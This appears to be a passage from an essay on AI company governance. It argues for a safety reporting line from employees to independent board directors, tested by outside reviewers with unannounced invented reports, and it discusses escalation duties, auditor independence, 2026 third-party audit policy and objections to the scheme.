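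Good governance on paper can hide technical failure. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed known weaknesses in its systems. A reviewer of a safety channel should therefore check a few closed reports to see whether anyone fixed the underlying problem.

### Testing the line

The reviewer would test the design by reading the charter and tracing hypothetical reports through it, including one that accuses the chief executive or the chair, and one that arrives on a Friday evening with the release due on Tuesday. If the procedure sends the Friday report to an office that does not open until Monday, the procedure is faulty, even if the staff are conscientious.

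The reviewer could test the reporting line by submitting invented reports without warning, including some shortly before a release. One director would hold a sealed list of them so that nobody delayed a real product over an invented danger. The reviewer would also check the logs, as a financial auditor would, and note how long each report took to reach the chair.

A few test reports can expose a broken channel but cannot prove that a channel is reliable, so the reviewer also needs the logs and interviews. If the channel loses one report in five, ten tests will still all arrive about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If 20 tests all arrive, the true loss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

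None of this helps if employees avoid the channel. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for developers to publish their policies, lists measures that would reveal this. Besides the numbers of reports and retaliation complaints, they include:

- what the company changed because of the reports;
- what share of the people who reported have since left, how satisfied they were and how often they appealed;
- whether staff know about the channel, understand it and trust it.

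AIWI's interviews suggest that the last of these deserves attention. One employee felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. A former employee said that managers automatically learned who had taken the company's whistleblowing training. If so, a company could keep excellent records of every report and still discourage the people who most needed to make one. AIWI's interviewees were willing to talk to a whistleblower charity, so they may be more distrustful than average. An anonymous survey of all staff would be better evidence.

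### What would count as a serious deficiency

Financial auditors grade a weakness by the size of the error it could let through. This method is hard to copy for AI because nobody can reliably measure the danger of an untested model. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues note that auditors have not agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review.

A definition based on time would avoid the problem. Under this definition, a deficiency would be serious if there were a reasonable possibility that a report of severe danger would not reach independent directors before the decision it concerns. The reviewer could apply the definition without knowing whether the danger is real.

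Sending two acknowledgements a week late would be a minor deficiency. Leaving several reports off the weekly list, none of them about an upcoming release, would be worse, and the whole committee should hear about it. The deficiency would be serious if a compliance officer withheld a report until after the model's release, even if the model turned out to be harmless. It would also be serious if the chief executive could end a delay alone, if a senior manager had punished someone for reporting, or if the chair did not open urgent notices.

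An adverse opinion on a company's accounts is public, and investors react to it. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full safety audit to the board and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Publishing even one sentence on whether the reviewer found a serious deficiency in the reporting channel would give the company a reason to fix it.

### The reviewer's duty to escalate

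A reviewer who finds a lost warning about next week's release cannot wait for the annual report. The contract should require the reviewer to tell the chair the same day, and to tell the full board if the committee has not acted within two business days. If the board does nothing and severe harm could follow, the reviewer should go to a public authority, which in California could be the Office of Emergency Services.

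This follows the same order as the rules for auditors who discover illegal acts, but those rules have the force of law. A reviewer acting under a contract could be sued for revealing secrets or lose the client. The contract would have to say that confidentiality does not cover such a notice and that dismissing the reviewer does not cancel the notice. Legislators could also protect reviewers from lawsuits, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a carefully limited form of this protection for auditors who act in good faith.

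Anthropic has accepted part of this for the people who review its risk reports. They may publish concerns about a report or the company's conduct, as long as they do not disclose confidential information. The trust must approve their selection. But a full review is required only when a very capable model's public risk report omits important information, or when the trust asks for one. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

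Dependence on fees is the other threat to the reviewer's independence. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were six AI developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. To stay below 10%, it would need more than ten such clients, and there are not that many leading developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be needed, and they want research on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they examine. Until there is such a method, the safety committee should at least be the one to choose, pay and dismiss the reviewer.

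### Outside auditing becomes policy

Governments and companies moved quickly towards outside audits of AI in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act much like accounting firms, checking both safety procedures and legal compliance. A senior OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

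In December the White House said that AI developers would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before settling what the auditors should check. A day later, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) described the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

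An auditor who already works inside the company would be well placed to test the reporting channel. This would add little to the cost and give employees another person to talk to. Whether auditors do it will depend on their terms of engagement, and a safety committee could ask now for those terms to include the channel.

### The case against copying

Some critics expect the reporting line to turn into box-ticking. A company could adopt all 12 clauses, appoint a friendly reviewer and publish a reassuring sentence every year. Boeing had a safety committee and a reporting portal, but its employees still distrusted the portal. Brundage and colleagues see a general dilemma for auditors, because rigid standards encourage box-ticking and loose ones let companies shop for a favourable opinion.

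Unannounced test reports partly address the risk of false reassurance, because they check whether a warning reaches the chair within 24 hours and a company cannot pass them with paperwork. They cannot show whether the directors took a real warning seriously, so some risk remains. It is greatest at a company that publishes its charter but none of its results.

A safety committee with a small staff could manage the volume of reports, despite the objection that directors already have too much to read. At the median rate for public companies, a developer with 5,000 employees would receive about 60 reports a year on all subjects. If half concerned safety, the chair would see one about every 12 days. The number could rise sharply if researchers began using the channel for ordinary scientific disagreements, and the committee would then need internal auditors to sort the reports without withholding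 any.

The hardest objection to answer is that only an outside regulator can help. Directors owe their position to the company's owners, and they face as much competitive pressure as the executives do. Hilton and colleagues had little faith in corporate structures. Schuett wants better ones but also thinks society should not rely on companies to adopt them voluntarily. Anthropic says in its own framework that third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to achieve safety across the industry.

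Supporters of a line to the board can reply that a regulator also needs someone to tell it what is happening. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, points out that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew long before outsiders did, and that companies often choose to suppress failures. A director can read a report and call the head of testing the same day, whereas a regulator may first have to establish jurisdiction. Regulation and a line to the board are also compatible, since Section 301 is itself a regulator's rule about what boards must do.

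A reporting line to the board helps when directors know little or nothing about a danger, but not when they have understood the warning and decided to take the risk. Enron's board approved the Raptor transactions each time it was asked, and a better hotline would not have changed its mind. A researcher whose directors have made that kind of decision needs an outside authority that can overrule them, and the charter should leave her free to go to that authority first.
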